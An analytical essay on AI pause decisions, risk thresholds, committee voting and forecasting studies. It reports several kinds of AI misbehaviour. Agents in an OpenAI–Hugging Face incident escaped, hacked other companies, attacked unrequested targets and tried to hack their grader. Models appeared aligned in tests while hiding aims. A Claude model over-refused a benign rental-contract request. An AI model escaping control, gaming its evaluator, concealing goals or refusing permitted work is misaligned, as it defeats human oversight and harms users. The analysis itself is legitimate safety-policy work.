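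In models that include safety progress, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that people should launch as soon as possible if the starting risk is low, or after a couple of months if progress is exceptionally fast. Even at higher risks, the best delay is usually a few years. It is longest when safety research makes slow but steady progress, because very fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. In many cases, Bostrom prefers moving quickly to the required capability and pausing briefly before full deployment.

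All of these plans depend on somebody stopping at the right moment. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post responding to the claim that current models aren't dangerous yet, doubts that anyone can halt an industry "on a dime". Stopping takes time, and companies would keep advancing into danger meanwhile. The post adds that a pause now would make later ones easier, since many people withhold support only because they think a pause is impossible. Decker, by contrast, treats a pause as something companies can use only once. Nobody has tried a pause, so there is little evidence either way.

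An optimist who plans to learn while building AI should at least want the ability to restrain its development, because an alarming finding is useless if no one can act on it. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) makes a strong case for creating that option, whether or not anyone uses it now. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that opponents of restraint who admit some realistic scenarios require it are in effect planning for humanity to die in those scenarios. He distinguishes between how fast people learn to build AI safely, how well they can measure the risk, and whether they can hold back, so an optimist who trusts her ability to measure the risk still needs the ability to hold back.

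### What the world loses while it waits

A pause has drawbacks even if it produces useful knowledge, and some of them depend on who pauses. If America pauses and China doesn't, China will catch up. Belrose expected the least careful researchers to join labs in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, and those countries' governments to use the pause to get ahead. Their progress would then set a deadline for ending the pause, which could lead to the rushed ending Belrose most wanted to avoid. Irving's conditional pause would limit this harm, because the company would start training again if its rivals carried on. But he concedes that companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do.

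A rushed end to a pause is dangerous because chips keep improving during it. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. After a ten-year pause, companies could suddenly train models with 16 times as much computing power for the same money, and after twenty years with 256 times as much. This jump is called the "hardware overhang". It matters much less for a short pause, since two years would give only about 1.7 times as much.

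A worldwide pause would remove the problem of rivals, but somebody would have to enforce it. Belrose thinks a global pause is unlikely, and that the government needed to maintain one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose an optimist puts the risk from AI at 2% and believes that an enforced pause has a 30% chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as extinction. Even if the pause would otherwise remove the AI risk completely, she should resume at any AI risk below 30%. She favors resuming mostly because she is pessimistic about governments, and an alarming finding would need a likelihood ratio of 21 to change her mind.

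This kind of argument can also persuade people who were not optimists. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, describes how its writer, an advocate of a pause, became warier of one after talking with an AI researcher, even though the Hugging Face break-in had just made many others more worried about AI. A person can change her mind about pausing without changing her estimate of the risk if her threshold for supporting a pause moves.

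wolajacy, who expects a pause to scare off investors, thinks that only the steady improvement of chips would then drive AI forward. Never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, on this view, because everyone alive today would die of something else. A pause would not forfeit all the medicine AI could provide, though. Scientists could go on using existing models to look for treatments, so the deaths that count against a pause are only those that stronger models would have prevented.

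### Would a pause ever end?

Most of these costs are modest if a pause lasts a year or two and enormous if it is permanent. Katja Grace thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, and she calls the stakes of overregulating "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating. She thinks badly designed rules would mostly cause unintended delay. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She also thinks they trust the present generation too much, because they want to make the choice now in case later generations fail to.

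Grace's argument is strong for anyone who thinks the risk is large, but weaker for an optimist than it seems. Suppose a permanent halt would forfeit the whole value of the future, and a temporary pause would remove the AI risk completely with no other downside. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance of never restarting is smaller than the AI risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% can accept almost any plausible chance of a permanent halt. Someone who puts it at 1% needs that chance to be below 1%, and Grace's belief that it is low may not be enough. If a world that never restarted would still keep half the value of the future, the second person's limit rises to 2%.

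A pause can end or become permanent. In 1974 biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments, then resumed them within two years under rules that matched safety precautions to the estimated danger. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear plants. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear power was still valuable, which is some evidence against Grace's view that people will come back to a technology if it is good enough. However, other countries kept their reactors, and countries that wanted AI badly enough could make a worldwide halt hard to maintain.

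Decker thinks a pause would be permanent for a different reason. He argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, because a model is too large for people to check by hand and any AI that checks it might be scheming too. A call for a pause is therefore "really a call for an AI stop". But he also compares alignment with language. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a visitor who hears islanders say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit", yet people understand each other well enough. Decker concludes that we will have to be content with alignment that works well enough without proof.

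He could accept the same for a pause. A government with a threshold of 10%, or even 1%, needs only enough evidence to bring its estimate below that figure, not proof that AI is safe. Decker's objection holds against a government that insists on proof, whose threshold is in effect zero. The biologists of 1974 could resume their experiments because they asked laboratories for suitable precautions, not a guarantee.

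Belrose doubted that governments would base decisions about a pause on evidence, and predicted that lifting one would become a culture-war issue "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". If so, even strong reassuring evidence might not end a pause, and people who support one in order to learn would have as much reason to worry as optimists do.

Countries can more easily agree to halt all progress, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting", than agree on how to approve the next step, or "green-lighting". To judge whether a new system is safe, an international body would probably need to see algorithms that the countries want to keep from one another. Negotiators might therefore agree on the halt and postpone deciding how to approve new systems. Carlsmith warns that if some developers evade the halt, that decision could become urgent quite quickly.

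## Whose decision can research change?

Many people are unsure whether AI will end in catastrophe. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes himself as one of them. Gowers, a mathematician, recently joined the scientific panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, had given up mathematical research partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he joined because he did not know how worried he should be.

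Someone who thinks the risk could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%, and who would support a pause at 1%, may not have to wait for new experiments. A month of reading the existing arguments might be enough for her to decide. Companies and governments have mostly read those arguments already. What could still change their minds depends on the evidence they expect to get and on who else has a say in the decision.

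### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, sets out what the company would do if alignment turned out to be easy, hard or impossible. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The main dangers are then misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to find safe ways of training AI and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques fail, and warn the world so that it stops dangerous AI. The company suggested that if the situation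 were nearly that bad, everyone might halt AI progress and work on safety in the meantime.

So evidence that changed Anthropic's view of which scenario it is in should change what it does. But Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't, but did not say how much would be sufficient.

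Anthropic's leaders still reason in roughly this way. Ben Mann, one of its founders, used the three scenarios in an interview in July 2025. He thought that evidence had moved the company away from both extremes. Its alignment techniques seemed to be working, which counted against the pessimistic scenario, but some models had appeared aligned in laboratory tests while pursuing hidden aims, which counted against the optimistic one. He put the chance of extinction or some other extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10%. Amodei, who heads the company, also takes a middle view, since he believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

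The intermediate scenario is too broad, because alignment may be solvable with enough effort while a particular company still has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. Someone who accepts at most a 1% risk would want to stop across most of Mann's range, while someone who accepts 10% would want to continue across all of it. The scenarios describe how hard alignment is but not how much risk is acceptable, so a company could become much more worried without reaching the point at which it plans to stop.

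### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In a podcast that same month, Amodei said he would want everyone to slow down a lot if models got a few years ahead while alignment techniques stayed where they were, and fourteen months later he called for a slowdown.

Amodei's explanation has as much to do with research as with danger. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't.

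Research can become able to change a person's decision even if her risk estimate and threshold stay the same. Suppose she puts the risk at 20% and would resume below 10%. If the best possible study of 2023 models was right 60% of the time, a reassuring result would have lowered her estimate only to 14%, and she would have stayed paused whatever the study found. If 2026 models allow a study that is right 90% of the time, a reassuring result lowers her estimate to 2.7%, and she resumes. Strong pessimists dispute that studies of 2026 models can be that accurate. They would say that going from 2023 models to 2026 models is like going from bacteria to mice, and that the jump to people is still ahead.

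Amodei also gives two reasons for greater alarm. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) trace it back to May in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an anniversary post named after the book. That month, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and in August an outside investigation showed that things had been much worse than OpenAI's first account implied. The agents worked as a swarm. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

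The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable. He thinks such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including his own, so he does not treat this incident as one company's mistake.

This evidence moved him from wanting full speed to wanting a slower pace, though he still opposes a pause. The option to slow down adds a second threshold, so more people are close to one. Suppose success is worth 1 and catastrophe −9, as before, and slowing down halves the risk but loses a twentieth of the value of success. A person should then go at full speed if she puts the risk below about 1%, slow down if she puts it between 1% and 19%, and stop if she puts it higher. The study that is right 90% of the time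 can change the choice of anyone whose estimate is between 0.11% and 68%. When the only options were to resume or stay paused, that range was 1.2% to 50%.

The upper threshold, where a company would stop, is harder to pin down. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI impossible, which is a very demanding condition if taken literally. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that safe AI is impossible does not meet it, even though her estimate of the risk is far above most of the thresholds discussed so far. Amodei does not seem to expect the condition to arise. In the 2025 podcast he dismissed as nonsense the idea that anyone could logically prove that AI can't be made safe.

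Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, adds that Amodei has to believe this because nothing else would justify his company's strategy of leading the race to raise everyone's standards. Amodei may still be right, but his promise would carry more weight if he named the finding that would trigger it and let someone outside the company judge whether that finding had been made.

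### A 50% risk and weak evidence

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, the middle of the possible range. He worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new research organization. The number expresses his view that several of the most basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he doesn't claim it is precise. He wants to pause now because he expects these debates to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

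In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Irving explained why he expects so little from the evidence. Today's models are still weaker than people in many ways, so people can usually judge and correct their work. Once models surpass people, they will increasingly supervise their own training. Irving expects their behavior to change during this transition, and every experiment so far was done before it.

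Irving has seen a smaller shift of this kind. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a model that answered factual questions and had learned fairly well not to say racist things. After the team trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely, but it also readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving partly agrees that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalize better, but he mentions that a recent Claude model refused to help him with a rental contract because it mistook the request for something like a cyberattack.

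Irving and Amodei were already disagreeing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behavior would still behave well when scaled up, and Irving doubted that it would generalize that far. AI has become much more capable since then, but neither has persuaded the other. This gives some support to Irving's forecast that the dispute will outlast the time available, although both now agree that the industry should slow down.

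Someone at 50% with a pause threshold of 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to change her decision. If each good test result on today's models has a ratio of 1.5, she needs six independent ones. If the tests share a blind spot, no number of them will be enough unless it hides fewer than one in nine dangerous cases. So if Irving is right about the evidence, 50% is an extreme prior, because researchers can find nothing before the decision that would lower it to 10%. An optimist at 1% is less extreme in this sense if she has a test that almost never gives a false alarm, because a bad result could raise her above the threshold.

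Irving is pessimistic about the evidence that will arrive in the next few years, and he founded Resolution with colleagues to look for better evidence. He calls the aim "buying the future", meaning that researchers should find ways to study superintelligence before it exists. AI companies do this by experimenting on their strongest models. Resolution wants to add small experiments that capture problems expected to appear later, and mathematical models of what superintelligent systems would do.

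One such problem came out of an experiment with people. Some researchers hope to supervise strong AI by having two models debate a question in front of a judge. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested the idea on human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that had a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and the dishonest debater could ask why nobody could point to the flaw if there was one. Irving says there is still no good solution.

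Findings like this could be worth more than another good test score because they concern superintelligence. Their strength depends on whether the theory describes superintelligence correctly, which nobody can check in advance. For now, they are also more likely to alarm than to reassure. Irving says that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any method of having models supervise stronger models would work. An obstacle with no known way around it might persuade Amodei to slow down further, but it would not change the position of Irving, who already wants to stop.

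Irving still thinks the problem is much easier than the strongest pessimists do. At a conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving held up his hand to show strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Both want a halt now, but they would probably disagree later about whether to resume, because a good theoretical result might be enough for Irving.

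If strong evidence is years away, much depends on whether people can hold development back for that long. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would restrain AI considerably as it approached systems powerful enough to transform the world, but he has doubts about restraint in practice. Governments can track advanced chips, which come from a specific supply chain, but they can't easily stop people from inventing better algorithms. As algorithms improve, the chips that escape control become more dangerous, which could limit how long a pause lasts and how much anyone learns during it. He also fears that an international regime would concentrate power, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

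Carlsmith wants the world to build the ability to slow or stop AI development. Without it, research loses much of its value to anyone who would otherwise continue. The 90% study is worth 0.31 to a person who puts the risk at 5%, all of it from stopping after an alarming result. If stopping has only an even chance of working, the study is worth half as much.

### When several people decide together

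No single person will decide whether to resume AI development. Suppose a committee of three has to choose. Each member would resume if the risk were below 10%, and their estimates of it are 2%, 30% and 95%. They commission the 90% study.

| Member's prior | After a reassuring result | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% (resume) | 16% (stay paused) |
| 30% | 4.5% (resume) | 79% (stay paused) |
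| 95% | 68% (stay paused) | 99% (stay paused) |

The committee would vote two to one to stay paused before the study, and two to one to resume after a reassuring result. But if the vote has to be unanimous, this study alone will never lead them to resume, because its best result leaves the most worried member at 68%.

Which member has the deciding vote depends on the voting rule. Under majority rule, it is the member at 30%, whom the study can sway. If resuming requires unanimity, it is the member at 95%, whom the study can't sway. If starting a pause requires unanimity, it is the member at 2%, and an alarming result would persuade her. With the same study, the committee could therefore agree unanimously to start a pause and never agree unanimously to end it.

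At present, any company that can afford to train frontier models may continue, so the least worried of them sets the pace. Irving told 80,000 Hours that slowing down might require the agreement of fewer than ten people. Research that convinced most scientists but none of those people would leave things as they are.

Many people want to replace this with a rule much closer to unanimity. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Broad consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity, so suppose it means that nine scientists in ten agree. Then the ban ends only when the ninetieth scientist in every hundred, counting from the least worried, is persuaded. If eleven in a hundred put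 the risk at 95%, the 90% study can't end the ban, even if its result is reassuring. Persuading those eleven would take a reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio above 171, which means a study that is right about 99.4% of the time.

The signatories might answer that they want this, since a mistake would affect everyone and be irreversible. That is a reasonable position, but people who hold it should not expect ordinary safety research to end the ban, and they should say whom they count as a scientist in the relevant field. Scientists who agreed about the evidence might still disagree about the word "safely". If two scientists both put the risk at 3%, one who accepts a 10% risk would use the word and one who accepts only 1% would not.

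Agreement is easier if people take each other's opinions seriously before the evidence arrives. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that his own impression of the risk is about 50%, but that he lowers it to 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's views. If the three committee members gave each other's opinions as much weight as their own and took the geometric mean of their odds, they would all start at about 35%. One reassuring result would then bring them to about 6%, and they could all agree to resume. But few people who are 95% sure of something this important believe that a colleague at 2% is as likely to be right as they are, so they will rarely move all the way to the average.

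### Research to persuade other people

A study can matter a great deal to someone whose own mind is made up, because it may change how others vote. Suppose a member at 5% replaces the one at 30%, so that the committee would vote to resume without further research. The member at 95% expects resuming to go very badly, and it is worth −8.5 to her in the units used above. If the committee commissions the 90% study, her expected score rises to −0.81, because an alarming result will turn both of her colleagues against resuming. She gains 7.7, more than seven times the value of success, from a study that cannot change her own view.

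On the original committee, which would stay paused without a study, she has the opposite motive, because the study might persuade the other two members to resume and she estimates they would usually be wrong to. The study is worth −0.81 to her, so she should vote against commissioning it. Someone who decides alone never loses by looking at free evidence, since she can always ignore it, but a committee member can lose because she can't make her colleagues ignore it.

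Companies are continuing to develop AI, so strong pessimists mostly have to persuade others to pause. This gives them a good reason to support research that they do not need themselves. Anthropic's plan for its pessimistic scenario is an example, because a company that had already concluded that alignment was impossible would be collecting evidence for others. If governments imposed a pause, strong optimists would have the same reason to support research, since reassuring findings could help persuade governments to lift it.

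The audience can reasonably ask what the people who paid for a study were hoping to find. Suppose a campaign group runs three independent studies, each right 90% of the time, and announces only that it has an alarming result. Even if resuming is safe, there is a 27% chance that at least one study is alarming. The announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, compared with 9 for a single study reported regardless of its result. It moves the member at 2% only to 7%, too little to change her vote. A full report of all three studies could have moved her much further. Publishing a study's design before it begins and every result afterwards makes research more persuasive as well as more accurate.

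It also matters whom a study is for. Alexander argues that a global pause needs an alarmed public, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while a safer race needs companies that take alignment seriously. He also argues that some ways of pursuing a pause harm efforts to make the race safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts this in general but thinks that reasonable efforts usually help with both, to different degrees. Published evidence is probably less likely than calls to quit one's job to force a choice between the two goals, since companies, politicians and the public can all read it.

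### Pauses that depend on what others do

Some findings that could change a decision have nothing to do with alignment. Under a conditional pause, a company stops only if its rivals stop, or starts again if they don't, so it has to find out what they are doing. Contrary to a common assumption, Irving thinks companies would not accept a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one, because they seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as what they would have about their rivals.

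The debate about countries has the same difficulty. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China slow down together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter grants that China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat. A government that paused only if China did too would have to decide, perhaps within months, which of these had happened.

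Suppose that a company will stay paused only while it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be pausing too, and that it starts at 30%. The rival publicly promises to stop. If a company that intends to stop is twice as likely to make this promise as one that doesn't, the estimate rises only to 46%, so the first company resumes training. Westover argues that a company that says it will stop once things become dangerous is hard to believe, whereas one that stops now, at a real sacrifice, shows that it is serious and gives governments more time to negotiate.

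Inspectors would give better evidence than promises. If an evaluator inside the rival company would notice a secret training run 95% of the time, a clean report would raise the first company's estimate that its rival has paused from 30% to about 90%. The evaluators that Amodei wants embedded in every frontier company could do this job, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Companies in the United States could admit one another's evaluators fairly soon if they chose to. Giving evaluators the same access to Chinese companies would require an agreement between governments, which is the last and most difficult part of his plan.

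## How far do beliefs about AI risk move when evidence arrives?

The examples so far assume that people update exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The closest look at how real people update comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2023, it paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), call the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal Risk Analysis published the results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

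Eleven participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum, and met members of the other side on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

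Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, attributed the change to how governments and the public were reacting to AI just after GPT-4 came out, not to anything their opponents had told them.

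Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each side could state the other's best arguments accurately. However, the participants mostly exchanged existing arguments, so the study is better evidence of how much debate changes beliefs than of how much new findings do. The organizers also picked people because they disagreed and left out most of those whose estimates were between 1% and 10%, so the study can't show how easily people in that range change their minds.

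### Comparing a question with an oracle

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of a larger question. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how high she would put the risk if it was. Her estimate of the risk if the answer was no follows from those two numbers and her current estimate.

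Rosenberg and colleagues compared each question with an oracle who knows whether the catastrophe will happen. They measured a person's uncertainty with a logarithmic formula, known as entropy:

H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

Her uncertainty, H(p), is zero when she is certain and greatest when she puts the probability at 50%. The oracle would remove all of it, so a question's score is the share of H(p) that she expects its answer to remove.

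At least half of the concerned participants had a question that scored 5% or more. A typical example would be a question with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes lowers a person's estimate of the risk from 25% to 6.2% and a no raises it to 29.7%. At least half of the skeptics had a question that scored nearly 10%, such as one with a 20% chance of a yes, where a yes raises a person's estimate from 1% to 3.4% and a no lowers it to 0.4%.

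The institute calls this measure "value of information", but it counts any change in belief, whether or not the person would then choose differently. If the threshold for pausing is 10%, with success worth 1 and catastrophe −9, the concerned person's question is worth 0.076 to her, about a tenth of the value of perfect information. The skeptic's question is worth nothing to her, because she would favor resuming whether her estimate was 3.4% or 0.4%. If the skeptic's threshold were 1.9%, as in Jones's model with γ at 3, the same question would be worth about 30% of the value of perfect information.

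### Each side would learn from different things

The table shows how the median participant in each group expected to respond to four of the questions. The study took each median separately, so the figures in a row don't average out exactly.

| Possible event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of it | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
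| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

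If the threshold for pausing is a 10% risk, the median concerned participant holds a middling view, because an agreed solution to alignment would lower her estimate from 25% to 2%, and she would then want to resume. The median skeptic's view is extreme, because no answer in the study would raise her estimate much above 1.5%. If the threshold is 0.5%, the skeptic's view is middling and the concerned participant's is extreme. The evaluators' conclusion would raise the skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, enough for her to support a pause, while even a solution to alignment would leave the concerned participant at 2%, still wanting to stay paused.

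For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants reasoned that if people they trusted had changed their minds, strong evidence must have turned up. They doubt that this was deference. Participants gave much less weight to a change of mind on the other side. An in-principle solution to alignment, accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, would not change the median skeptic's estimate. The skeptics tended to doubt long theoretical arguments and wanted real-world evidence of AI causing harm or seeking power.

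The evaluators' question did the most to narrow the expected gap between the two sides. The organizers had in mind METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the median pair of opponents, one put the risk at 0.2% and the other at 22.9%. Their gap would widen to about 30 points if evaluators found these abilities and narrow to about 19 if they didn't. Weighting the two cases by how likely the pair thought them, the researchers expected the gap of 22.7 points to shrink by about 1.2, mainly because the concerned participant would become less worried if evaluators found nothing alarming.

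Some people concerned about AI risk would be reassured if METR discovered dangerous abilities in a model, because it would mean that evaluators were catching such models in time. Others in this group thought it would mean that powerful AI was closer. So people who roughly agree about the risk, and agree that a finding is important, may still revise their estimates in opposite directions when it arrives.

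People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. One question was whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that such deaths would raise their risk estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also expected most new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet three of them said they became less worried because of how policymakers reacted. The scores are therefore rough guides to what would change people's estimates.

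### Could better questions move people further?

The institute tried a more laborious way of finding cruxes. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would substantially change their estimates of extinction from AI, and turned the responses into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their own estimates. Among questions due to be answered in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

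Even so, the best question was worth only 6.3% as much as an oracle's answer. It was about AI causing deaths on a large scale by 2050 and a failed response to them. The second best, at about 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voters out of a national election. The most informative of the popular questions, about success in aligning superintelligence, scored 0.3%. These scores come from only eight forecasters' quick judgments about tiny probabilities, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern, which matches what the skeptics had said in 2023.

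For these forecasters, then, the most informative evidence would be a disaster or near-disaster involving AI already in use. Safety research during a pause can't produce that kind of evidence, and a pause that works makes such events less likely. Researchers could, however, use a pause to test existing models for dangerous abilities. Among the kinds of result that would have moved the skeptics' median tenfold in the 2023 study, this was the only one a laboratory could plausibly deliver.

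### What has happened since 2023

AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had reached 94%. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions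 in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

The institute's own 2022 tournament had the same result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, however, and superforecasters were further off. Superforecasters predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. Forecasts made closer to the event have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judged the median predictions for that year's benchmarks mostly close, except on a test of hacking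 skills, where models did 20 percentage points better than forecasters expected.

However, the participants' answers in 2023 implied that none of this should have changed their estimates of the risk much. One question they considered was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which recent results appear to settle. The median skeptic thought a yes was 20% likely and expected to put the risk at 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The median concerned participant expected to be a little less worried after a yes.

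Another question was whether AI would match skilled human forecasters, and the skeptics expected a yes to double their estimate to 0.2%. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), however, found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals did slightly better than the ten best AI systems, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a skeptic who counts this as a yes would be far below a 10% threshold.

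The Hugging Face incident is closer to what the skeptics wanted to see because it is a real-world event rather than a theoretical argument. It does not settle the evaluators' question, which requires METR or a similar group to conclude within the next four years that models can also acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. On the 2023 figures, a skeptic who decided that the incident was close enough would raise her risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. She had given such a finding only a 1% chance by 2030, so she should also ask whether her other expectations about AI are too optimistic.

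The best source on whether forecasters have changed their minds is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. In the spring of 2026 it repeated an earlier question for the first time, asking how much AI will affect society by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger effect than they had nine months before. But a large effect can be good or bad, and the survey closed on May 11, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. In the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. If the panel answers that question again, the change in its estimates will be a much better test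 of how far beliefs about risk move with evidence.

A skeptic could accept that she was wrong about benchmarks and still think that extinction is very unlikely. In 2023 both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. The skeptics doubted that AI would want to kill everyone, or could, and they expected society to change slowly. Their median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming is some evidence against such a distant date. But Todd notes that forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, which fits the skeptics' view that society absorbs new technology slowly.

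Correctly predicting the speed of AI progress doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, either. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it described. Company leaders' forecasts were also close. Yet Lifland, who helped write the scenario, wants an immediate pause, and Amodei, who runs one of those companies, does not.

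### Beliefs about catastrophe and choices about a pause

The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues measured participants' beliefs but did not ask how much risk they would accept. Some of the skeptics volunteered an answer. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Those percentages are close to the two groups' median estimates of the chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, which were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned participants. Someone who would accept neither risk can decide what to do without settling which estimate is right.

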